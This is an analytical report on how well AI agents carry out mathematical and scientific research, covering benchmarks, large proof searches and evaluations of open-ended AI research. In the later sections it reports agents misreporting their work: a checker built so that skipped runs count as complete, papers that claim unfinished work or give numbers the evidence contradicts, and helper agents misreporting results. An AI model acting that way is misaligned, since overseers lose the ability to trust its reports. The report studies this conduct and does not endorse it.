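OpenAI also asked its staff who had come up with the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all of them, though models had helped carry them out. Pre-training specialists said they had developed some solutions together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas.

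The Rundown AI's interviewees credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped generate key pre-training insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out less than three months later. That would be a fast change, but the evidence is a few people's recollections, and it is often hard to tell where an idea came from in a long exchange with an agent. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

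In September, OpenAI found that very little of the text its agents produced was high-level planning. This doesn't show that agents plan badly, because researchers may prefer to do the planning themselves, and a plan is much shorter than the code needed to carry it out.

### Rebuilding existing programs

One way to test assigned work is to ask for something that already exists, so that the result can be checked against the original. In *Import AI 466*, Clark (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents must reimplement 25 existing programs. One of them, which selects and reorders columns in data files, has 87,000 lines of code.

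Agents rebuilt 17 of the 25 programs perfectly at least once, and scored over 99% at least once on another four. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both rebuilt the program gotree in several programming languages, for $100–400. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the benchmark may be a little too easy.

"At least one perfect version" is a generous standard because it gives an agent that succeeds on one run in ten the same credit as an agent that succeeds every time. That difference in reliability matters little when each version can be tested automatically and the failures discarded, but it matters a great deal when someone has to inspect them by hand.

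Reimplementation also removes most of the decisions that make software research difficult. Somebody has already decided what the program should do, and the original proves that the task is possible. A researcher who tries a new method doesn't know whether it can work, so they have to decide when to stop. Success on MirrorCode is good evidence that agents can carry out long programming assignments, but it hardly tests whether they can decide when to stop.

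### Known answers and open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is the strongest case for AI at expert level, because a computer can check even a new result. An easier test uses problems whose authors already know the answers. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of such problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. The best model solved about 5% of Tier 4 when Epoch launched it in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% when OpenAI released it in September 2026.

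Epoch had corrected the collection in between, after finding errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems. The corrections explain little of the rise. Even if 42% of Tier 4 problems had been faulty and no model could have received credit for them, the first model would have solved only about 9% of the sound ones.

FrontierMath Erdős instead uses problems that nobody had solved. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 (3%) within a fixed budget. A simple explanation for the gap between this score and the 97.6% on Tier 4 is that the open problems are harder. At least one mathematician could solve each Tier 4 problem, while people have tried and failed to solve the open ones. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that models can only find answers that people have already found.

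The 3% is also hard to compare with expert level. A typical professional mathematician with the same budget might well solve none of the 68 problems, in which case Astra would already be ahead. But anyone paying for the work also pays for the failures, and Astra used the budget for 34 problems for each one it solved.

### Two large searches

Companies have also tried spending far more on a single famous problem. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes two such attempts from the summer of 2026.

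In the earlier one, an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, and left every mathematical choice to the model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, predicts that certain points of a function, called its nontrivial zeros, all lie on one line. Claude proved that more than 66% of the zeros lie on that line, but it didn't prove the full hypothesis. The best earlier result, from 2020, was about 42%.

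Claude started with more than 600 ideas, coordinated about 60 other agents and wrote about 31 million tokens of mathematics. Human mathematicians then condensed the argument, reviewers looked for gaps, and a computer checked the proof. Someone has since independently proved the same result by a different method, which makes an undetected error very unlikely.

In September, OpenAI announced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with some quantity becoming infinite in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours and produced a proof that a flow can break down this way when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. The proof doesn't address the version without an outside force, which is what most people mean by the Navier–Stokes problem.

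If all 10,000 agents had run throughout, they would have worked for 880,000 hours, or 440 years at 2,000 hours a year. They wrote about 130 billion tokens. According to an outside estimate, this would cost a customer several million to about ten million dollars. The same source's guess is that OpenAI itself spent about one million on computing. The result shows that a company can buy mathematical results that experts had not reached, which may matter more in practice than whether one agent equals one mathematician. The result doesn't establish that equality, because no typical professional has comparable time and resources.

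The agents may also have had some human guidance. Two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had already developed an approach for fluids driven by an irregular force. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic extended it to smooth forces, working with Claude and Codex. By mid-August they had proofs for two related sets of equations. Buckmaster says OpenAI started its search after hearing of their progress. OpenAI says it investigated and ruled out any influence from what Buckmaster had typed into Codex. Knowing that an approach looks promising is a large part of solving a problem, so the dispute matters for judging how much of the work the agents did alone.

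In late September, independent mathematicians had not finished reviewing OpenAI's 166-page report. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for a solution, said the problem "has apparently been settled" but postponed its formal evaluation. OpenAI's computer check of the proof took only 17 hours. Reviewers also had to confirm that the computer had checked the statement OpenAI announced.

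### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with an internal version of Claude. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogous result in an easier area of mathematics. Stepanov had used a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a series of transformations, and Claude calculated how many were needed. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

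He released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Lean confirms that the argument proves the statement at the top of the file. Anyone relying on the proof also has to know that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that nobody has added an assumption or left a step unfinished, and that the checking software works.

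A day later, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which support Lean and its main library of mathematics, certified both the statement and the proof. Two tools confirmed that the statement matched the library's own version of the hypothesis, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that several independent programs checked the proof, and that two of these come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims to have proved a more general version.

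Very few mathematical results have been checked so thoroughly so soon, but no human fully understands the proof yet, as the Fields medallist James Maynard noted. He said he was "super excited", but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. The Clay Institute requires a solution to be published and generally accepted by mathematicians, with a wait of at least two years, before it considers a prize, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Zvi's *AI #196*. The shorter version should be easier to study, though it is still long.

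The proof is far beyond what a typical professional mathematician could do, and it is hard to argue that Claude, which contributed crucial steps, lacks mathematical ability. But an expert chose the approach and found the substitute for Stepanov's technique, so the result doesn't show what Claude would have done alone. The August result is better evidence of that, because a non-mathematician supplied only the problem and Claude chose among its own ideas. Neither result tests whether an AI can find a problem worth solving, because mathematicians have known for over a century that this one was worth solving.

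### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from the internal model behind its Navier–Stokes result. Many came with formal proofs that a computer can check. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error in an argument that other work depended on, and revised 14 more. OpenAI made further corrections later that month.

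These 17 manuscripts, 2.4% of the total, are the ones with problems that somebody found and fixed within a day. Nobody could have read all 722 by then, so 2.4% isn't an error rate. A single referee spending a week on each manuscript would need almost 14 years. Formal proofs greatly reduce this work, but somebody still has to confirm that each one states the right theorem and that the theorem is new.

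Gusev and Bernal Neira ran into the same problem on a smaller scale. They gave groups of ordinary coding agents a topic or a whole field, along with access to papers and computing tools, and told them to keep making correct and useful progress, but supplied no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but estimated that a full review would take months. They had also told fresh agents to review every result, which may have removed some mistakes before a person looked.

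They conclude that the bottleneck has moved from producing results to reviewing them. They mention a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. In the cost formula given earlier, *c* has fallen but *v* has not. Slow reviewing is not clearly due to a missing capability in AI, though, because part of the delay comes from people wanting to check the work themselves, and they might still want to if the agents were always right.

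These results use very different standards for counting successes.

| Work | Successes | Cost | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, October 2026 | 46% | Median of $2,400 per researcher per day for all agent use | Tasks with uncertain outcomes |
| MirrorCode | 17 of 25 programs | $100–400 for gotree | Failed runs on programs that an agent also rebuilt perfectly |
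| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | — | Nothing, but the authors knew the answers |
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 68 problems | A fixed budget | Nothing |
| Navier–Stokes | One proof, under review in September | Outside estimate of several million to about $10 million at list prices | Any searches that failed |
| OpenAI's manuscripts | 722 | — | Problems the model tried and did not solve |

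A count of successes can't show how reliable a model is. At Astra's success rate on the Erdős problems, a model would have to attempt about 24,500 problems of similar difficulty to solve 722. A much better model, or one working on easier problems, might need fewer than a thousand attempts. Both would produce the same number of manuscripts, but only the better model would be of much use to a mathematician with one particular problem to solve.

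### Sudden progress on a smooth curve

The mathematical results seem to have come from gradual progress rather than the sudden addition of a missing capability, judging by the account of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He says OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year. After it upgraded to a model that was better at predicting text, it began to get answers to long-standing questions in quick succession.

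OpenAI measures prediction by log-perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next token in unseen text. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and the upgraded model about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability assigned to the correct next token rose from about 40% to 47% (e^−0.91 and e^−0.76). This modest improvement came before a large change in what the model could prove.

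Steady improvement can appear as a sudden change, depending on how success is tested. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, any wrong step ruins it, and a computer can recognise a correct proof. If the attempts are independent, the chances of producing a correct proof are as follows.

| Success at each step | One attempt | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% | 8% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 69% |
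| 90% | 12% | Over 99.9% |

Between 70% and 90%, the model goes from rarely solving the problem to almost always solving it, without gaining any new ability. The change would be less sharp in practice, because real attempts are not independent and a model that misses an idea once will often miss it again. Even so, a sudden run of successes is weak evidence that one capability had been missing. A missing capability is still possible, since OpenAI may have changed more in the upgrade than Pachocki describes.

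Pachocki thinks deep learning research could see a similar run of discoveries "as soon as 2027", because simple ideas have often gone unnoticed for years. Training experiments have measurable results, but running one can cost far more than checking a proof. If checking a proof costs $10 and testing a new training method costs $100,000, a hundred attempts cost $1,000 in mathematics and $10 million in deep learning. An AI doing deep learning research would then have to pick promising ideas before testing them, while the mathematical agents could often try everything instead.

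## Open-ended research, where the question and the standard must be judged

Research is open-ended when nobody has fixed the method or the test of success in advance. The researcher has to choose a direction, decide what evidence would settle the question, notice when an approach has failed, and judge whether the finished work is good enough. People in the field call skill at these decisions "research judgement" or "taste".

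AI companies still leave most of these decisions to people. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, looked at agents inside four leading AI companies in early 2026 and found no evidence that any of the companies relied on them to set research agendas or budgets (cited in Kanke, 2026, *RTASTE*). In November, OpenAI described people as "a core part of the AI research loop", and some of its researchers complained that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop", according to Infobae. But companies may have reasons other than the agents' ability for keeping these decisions with staff, so better evidence comes from giving an agent a whole project and seeing where it goes wrong.

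### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent the main question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. Each paper's authors then graded the agent's work as if reviewing it for the conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't have memorised the answer or found it online, and the graders have already spent months on the same question.

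The first paper was about the characters, or personas, that a language model can adopt and how to control them. The second was about detecting distribution shift for models that work with tables of data. Distribution shift happens when new data differ systematically from the data a model learned from. The questions contained no hints about promising approaches.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. Each had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, further credit for renting chips, and full web access. They could delegate work to other agents and ask for AI reviews of their drafts. People intervened three times, to fix a bug in the harness, extend the five-day deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable rewrite.

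| Criterion | Personas | Distribution shift |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| **Overall** | **2 out of 6 (reject)** | **1 out of 6 (strong reject)** |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their co-authors to predict the outcome. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but they didn't. The co-authors' median estimate of the chance of a weak accept or better was 30%.

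The team spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They identified five recurring failures:

- poor judgement about what makes research publishable
- uncreative responses to problems in the research design
- failure to abandon approaches that weren't working
- poor awareness of the time and money available
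- drift away from explicit instructions

### Choosing a direction

Both authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early approaches. At least on these two questions, the agents' weakness was not in proposing a direction.

The authors had supplied the questions, though. Kanke tested what agents propose when they must find a question themselves. He gave six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, seven recent papers on language processing. Each model read a paper and proposed five small experiments, once as a single agent and once as a team of agents. It also predicted whether each experiment would pass a threshold it had set, and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were to pursue. Other agents then tried to carry out every experiment, including those ranked last, and three AI models judged the results.

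The models judged 194 of the 415 experiments to be sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a way few researchers would have thought of. About two-thirds of all the experiments built on the original paper, a quarter checked one of its claims, and 5% opened a new direction. The agents tended to have the same ideas. For one paper, the four larger models all began with the same check of a correctness argument, whether they worked alone or as a team.

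A single agent produced sound, valuable and new experiments for roughly $8 each, including the cost of running them. At that price, a laboratory could run everything an agent proposed, so how the agent ranks its proposals matters only for more expensive experiments.

The evidence that these rankings help is weak. In 38% of cases, the agent's top-ranked experiment was the one the AI judges valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But it beat the experiment the agent had written down first by only three percentage points (95% confidence interval −8 to 15), so the rankings could be moderately useful or slightly harmful. Agents mostly ranked their ideas in the order they had written them, and they tended to write the obvious ones first.

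Kanke didn't have human researchers rank the same experiments, so the study can't show whether people would do better. People also find it hard to judge ideas before anyone has tried them. Kanke describes work by Si and colleagues in which expert reviewers rated ideas from language models as more novel than ideas from people. When researchers carried out the ideas, the models' advantage disappeared.

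### Deciding what evidence would settle the question

In the shadow evaluations, the agents tested their good hypotheses poorly. They used small datasets that were synthetic or hand-picked, and drew conclusions too quickly. The personas agent had planned to spend 42 hours exploring and to compare three methods. It committed to the first method after five hours, when that method gave some positive results, and never tried the other two. The agent working on distribution shift rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no detector of the kind it was looking for could work. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap".

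Weak tests do so much damage because an agent can drop an idea after learning almost nothing about whether it works. Suppose an idea has a one-in-three chance of working, and a small test detects a working idea 30% of the time and wrongly passes a bad one 5% of the time. If the idea fails this test, the chance that it works falls only from 33% to 27%. If it fails a larger test that detects working ideas 90% of the time, the chance falls to 5%.

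The order of testing made this worse. The agents tested their most ambitious hypothesis first and then moved on to safer ones, so a series of weak tests left them with the least interesting idea. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

Better models seem to design better tests. Kanke had AI reviewers judge whether each sound experiment gave informative evidence for or against its hypothesis. The reviewers found that 74% of the sound experiments from GPT-6.1 Sol did, but only 38% of those from GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model from the same company. Luna's experiments were sound just as often as Sol's.

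GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol also set themselves stricter tests. They usually required the whole margin of error to clear the threshold, while the Claude models usually required only the central estimate to clear it. The two GPT models passed 25% of their own tests, and the Claude models passed 52%. A low pass rate can therefore be a sign of careful research, and training agents to confirm their predictions would reward them for setting easy tests.

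Designing an experiment didn't help an agent much in predicting its outcome. The agent's predictions were more accurate than assuming the average pass rate. But a fresh copy of the same model that had read only the paper and the five proposals did about as well, even though the agent had also searched the literature and could read the paper's code.

### Abandoning a failed line

Both agents in the shadow evaluations responded to criticism by repeating experiments and adding checks, but neither started over. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats until the papers were honest but contained little of interest. They could have restarted by giving the question to a fresh agent that didn't know about the failed attempts, but they rarely did, even though they used fresh agents for other purposes.

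The design may have encouraged this, because the agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had failed, which made a paper about negative results an attractive option. But the agent working on distribution shift still had more than 100 hours left when it rejected its last new approach, so it had plenty of time to look for another.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, found the same behaviour in other fields. They asked ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The 15 problems come from fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and can all be worked on entirely by computer. About half have no single score to improve. In one, for example, the agent has to find the conditions under which a theory of plasma stops making correct predictions,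 and decide which experiments would show this.

The scientists also set the conditions a successful paper had to meet, and the agents received all of them. The agents had the original code and data, substantial computing power and no time limit. If an agent stopped early, the harness restarted it and asked it to check its own work, up to five times. GPT-6 Astra judged every paper against the conditions four times.

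None of the 135 papers from nine agents met all the conditions. Lee and colleagues examined how the agents had worked on 64 of them. In 34 of those, the agent recognised that it had not met a requirement but reported the shortfall in the paper instead of trying to fix it. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, developed a method that beat the existing one on part of the data but lost to it on the full dataset. The method also missed its efficiency target and did worse on three other materials. Sol acknowledged these problems but wrote the paper without trying to fix them.

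Reporting a negative result is good scientific practice and often the right decision. Lee and colleagues object that the agents stopped pursuing a goal they still had the time and computing power to reach. A human researcher might also stop there, but would normally have to defend the decision to a supervisor or colleague.

Agents also struggle when success is a measured improvement. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which asks agents to invent a machine learning technique as good as one from a recent paper. For the first version, Epoch chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models being tested had never seen the SDPO paper. Any new technique that brings the same improvement as SDPO would count.

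The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, although they used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. So a clear measure of success doesn't make up for the lack of a good idea. But the comparison is harsh, because SDPO worked well enough to publish, and researchers don't usually publish methods that fail. A typical researcher with the same budget might also achieve only a small part of its gain.

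### Judging the finished work

The agents' AI reviewers found many of the faults that the original authors later raised. The table lists some of the closest matches from the agents' final reviews of their own papers.

| Paper | Original author's criticism | Agent's own review |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | The main traits "appear hand-picked" | The traits were hand-picked and gave "the friendliest possible case" |
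| Personas | The measure was weak and possibly circular | A fixed list of words might measure the topic instead of wordiness |
| Personas | The writing was "dense and heavily hedged" | One passage "argues with hypothetical reviewers" |
| Distribution shift | The conclusion went far beyond a few failed attempts | Six hand-designed statistics could not show that there was no advantage |
| Distribution shift | The paper made no original positive contribution | The result "largely confirms an existing prior" |

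The agents therefore had the criticism they needed. They failed to see which faults were fatal because the reviews listed the serious ones among many small ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They also gave too much weight to praise. One outside reviewing tool, more lenient than the others, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports.

This doesn't show that AI reviewers can recognise good research. Both papers were bad, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The agents' reviewer was also too generous, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers that Kirgis and colleagues rejected outright.

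Many agents check their work too leniently, as Lee and colleagues saw in 58 of the 64 cases they examined. In one case, Claude Fable 5 had planned to test four mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch program included only one of the settings. Fable then wrote a checker that used the launch program's list, so it reported that all 41 runs were complete, although four planned runs had never started. A checker based on the original plan would have found the omission.

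Agents also stop early. Both agents in the shadow evaluations spent less than half of their model budgets, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected it again. In *Into the Unknown*, which had no time limit, GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted only 1.3 hours, according to Inc. Russia. Astra still did better than every other agent. Lee and colleagues found no sign that an agent's longer runs produced better papers than its shorter ones. But the agents chose when to stop and may have worked longer on harder problems, so more time could still help.

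False claims were common in the 135 papers studied in *Into the Unknown*, and 114 of them failed an integrity check. The check covers, for example, whether the reported numbers trace back to recorded results, according to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a follow-up study of the same papers. In 90 papers, the description didn't match the code; in 85, the numbers contradicted the evidence; and in 68, the agent claimed work it hadn't completed.

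Claude Opus 4.8 failed the integrity check on all 15 of its papers, but Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that it misrepresented its experiments in the shadow evaluations. The standard probably explains part of the difference, since Lee and colleagues fail a paper for any mismatch, including a careless one. The harness in the shadow evaluations may also have helped, since the main agent had instructions to check its helper agents' work. The helpers misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case.

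### How far the objections weaken these results

Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers in the shadow evaluations also knew that an AI wrote them, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which could have affected how they designed the study and read the logs. They published the reviews. They also released the logs and the agent's paper for the question that is now public, so others can check their judgement on that question.

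| Test | Research problems | Newest models | Who or what judged success | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow evaluations | 2 | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol | The original authors | The standard of a leading conference |
| InnovationEval | 1 method to match | Frontier models available by October 2026 | Measured improvement | A published method |
| *Into the Unknown* | 15 | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra, using the scientists' conditions | None |
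| RTASTE | 7 starting papers | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 | Three AI models | None |

The later tests largely address the objection about biased reviewers. InnovationEval measures an improvement regardless of who made it or how. In *Into the Unknown*, the scientists set their conditions before seeing any papers and let the agents choose their methods. That study also has a larger sample, and its agents check their work too leniently and give up on goals they could still pursue, two weaknesses also found in the shadow evaluations.

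But Inc. Russia reports that scientists agreed with the AI judge on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time. If the judge was usually too strict when they disagreed, some of the papers may have deserved to pass. GPT-6 Astra also judged its own work, though this can't explain why all of its papers failed.

The score of zero also makes the agents look further from success than they are, because a single unmet condition fails the whole paper. GPT-6 Astra met 84% of the conditions that concerned the research itself and the required files. Small shortfalls compound, as they do in a long proof. An agent with an 84% chance of meeting each of 20 independent conditions would produce a fully successful paper only 3% of the time. Raising that chance to 97% would increase the success rate to 54%.

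Some of the conditions were also about records rather than science. Of the 135 papers, 128 lacked adequate files, such as a dated plan written before the experiments or a full log of each training run. Many human scientists might fail this requirement too. The AI judge found that 83 papers missed their scientific targets. The other 52 apparently reached them, though some of those failed the integrity check. On a looser standard, four of Astra's 15 papers met at least 90% of the scientists' conditions for success.

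None of the tests measures expert level directly, because none gives people the same time and resources as the agents. The work behind the two NeurIPS papers took months and used far more computing power than the agents did. A typical researcher might also fail to write a publishable paper in six days. The time limit would excuse a thin paper more easily than a badly reasoned one, and the reviewers complained mostly about the choice of data and experiments. A fairer test would give researchers who had not seen the question the same six days and budget, then have reviewers grade all the papers without knowing who wrote them.

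Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that tests like these go out of date quickly, because a failure is evidence only about one model on one date, whereas later models keep the abilities already demonstrated and add to them. This is a good reason not to treat the shadow evaluations as a measure of current AI, since Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra came out after them.

However, some failures have persisted from one generation of models to the next. *InnovatorBench* (Wu, 2026) found that Claude 4 and GPT-5, both from 2025, were impatient and managed resources poorly. Kirgis and colleagues found both weaknesses again in Opus 4.8. Gusev and Bernal Neira recommend repeating the same experiment as new models arrive.

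### Is research judgement one capability?

Some of the five failures, such as the poor standards, the uncreative responses and the failure to backtrack, could come from giving too little weight to bad news. An agent that gave it enough weight would run a larger test when a reviewer called its evidence thin, start again when its drafts kept failing, and keep working while it had money left.

A single missing capability wouldn't explain everything. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, even though the agents had acknowledged their instructions early on. They seem to have lost track of these instructions when the harness condensed their earlier work. The agents also managed their budgets badly, in ways too different for one simple explanation. Opus 4.8 left most of its budget unused, while GPT-5.6 Sol spent all of its $3,000 in just over two days of a six-day project.

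The shadow evaluations' co-authors also disagree about the cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became locked into their early beliefs. The label "research judgement" could cover both.

In *Into the Unknown*, scientists gave agents both the question and the standard, but the agents still checked their work badly and gave up too soon. They probably lacked more than the ability to choose a question and set a standard. Criticism wasn't enough either, since agents in the shadow evaluations received plenty of it. These results suggest that agents are weak at deciding what to do after something goes wrong.

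To test whether a different model and harness would help, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about distribution shift with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex instead of Opus in OpenClaw. Whenever the agent stopped early, a second copy of the model reviewed the paper and the harness sent the agent back to work. Sol found a real dataset, whereas Opus had relied mostly on artificial changes to its data. But Sol also ran experiments that were too small, and it contributed nothing new.

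They had also tried to improve the OpenClaw harness before the main runs. They required at least 48 hours of exploration, but let another agent waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient. They then asked Claude Fable 5 to redesign the harness using logs from earlier trial runs. Fable made sweeping changes based on single examples, much the same mistake it was supposed to fix.

Better memory would probably help agents follow instructions, but it is unlikely to fix their other problems. The bug in OpenClaw made the distribution shift agent lose part of its accumulated context 14 times and the personas agent five times, but Kirgis and colleagues saw no difference in the quality of the agents' papers or in how they failed. Two runs are weak evidence, but Sol had similar problems in a harness without the bug.

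Memory that lasts from one project to the next could matter more. Researchers learn what counts as enough evidence partly from years of failed projects and rejected papers. An agent that began each project with the lessons of the last hundred might learn the same thing, so poor judgement could result from a lack of continual learning. These tests can't show whether it does, because each agent began every project with no memory of earlier ones.

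More training is the obvious alternative. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if an AI could reliably judge research quality, developers could use it to train better research agents quickly, but existing AI judges may not be good enough. Kanke cites one study in which models judging research proposals were strongly biased towards approving them, and another in which automated judges predicted experts' preferences little better than chance. Training an agent to satisfy such a judge might only teach it to write convincing proposals.

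**Persistence.** The best evidence that ordinary progress is helping comes from comparing models from the same company in *Into the Unknown*.

| Model | Integrity conditions met | Research and file conditions met |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 84% |

Opus 5.5 came out two months after Opus 5 and met far more of the integrity conditions. Astra passed the whole integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, while Sol did so on six. These gains came without any announced change in how the models learn, so they are hard to reconcile with the idea that agents lack one capability that ordinary progress can't improve.

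Agents' failure to start again may be more persistent than their other failures, because an agent can report its experiments accurately and meet most of the conditions without getting any better at recognising that its whole approach is wrong. Lee and colleagues appear to have examined the 64 cases before they added Opus 5.5 and Astra, so their counts are weak evidence of whether the newest models abandon failed approaches more readily.

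A narrower kind of help could show whether the bottleneck is knowing when to give up. A person could read an agent's results once a day and say only "continue" or "start again". If the agent's papers became much better, knowing when to give up would be the missing ability. If they stayed poor, the agent would also need better ideas or better experiments. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations with more papers and newer models, which would be a good opportunity to try this.

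## What one more doubling would do to success on tasks

People who expect ordinary progress to close the gap often measure that progress in doublings. The effect of a doubling depends on what is being measured, and some measures of AI cannot double.

Training compute, the number of calculations a company uses to train a model, can double. So can a time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled human) that a model completes at a stated success rate. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score Epoch AI calculates for each model from many benchmarks, can rise by points but can't meaningfully double, because it has no natural zero. Adding 100 to every score would turn 75 and 150 into 175 and 250, which are still 75 points apart, but the second is no longer twice the first. Anthropic's version of the ECI, which it uses to track its own models, can't meaningfully double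 either.

The horizon is more useful here than compute because a formula connects it to the chance of success. Doubling compute doesn't necessarily double what a model can do.

### How METR measures a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One of the longest, making a program for testing financial trades run much faster, takes eight hours. METR paid professionals with about five years of experience to do most of the tasks, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. AI agents then tried each task about eight times, and a program marked the results. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks.

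For each agent, METR fits a curve that relates success to task length:

log-odds of success = b × log₂(h / t)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and *b* is the slope. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the log-odds are zero and the chance of success is 50%. Each time the horizon doubles, the log-odds on every task rise by *b*.

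Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it tracks new models. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent works alone for two hours.

A model with a 50% horizon of a given length succeeds on about half of tasks that long, but its success rate can vary widely from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying can help only with the mixed tasks. If the model succeeds on those half the time, ten independent attempts, with a perfect way to identify a successful one, would raise overall success from 50% to only 67%. A model with a longer horizon can succeed at some of the tasks that GPT-5 always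 failed.

### From 50% to 64%

METR added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to the tracker in May 2026. It estimates the model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more and its 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. The figures that follow are calculated from these estimates, not measured.

The 80% horizon of 3.1 hours is 2.37 halvings below the 50% horizon of 16 hours. The log-odds of success rise from 0 to 1.39 over that range, so the slope is 1.39 / 2.37 = 0.59 per halving of task length. If the true 50% horizon is longer than 16 hours, the slope is shallower, so 0.59 is the most it can be. At that slope, one doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8, which raises a task with a 50% chance of success to 64%. Raising the same task to 90% takes about 3.8 doublings, and raising it to 99% takes about 7.8.

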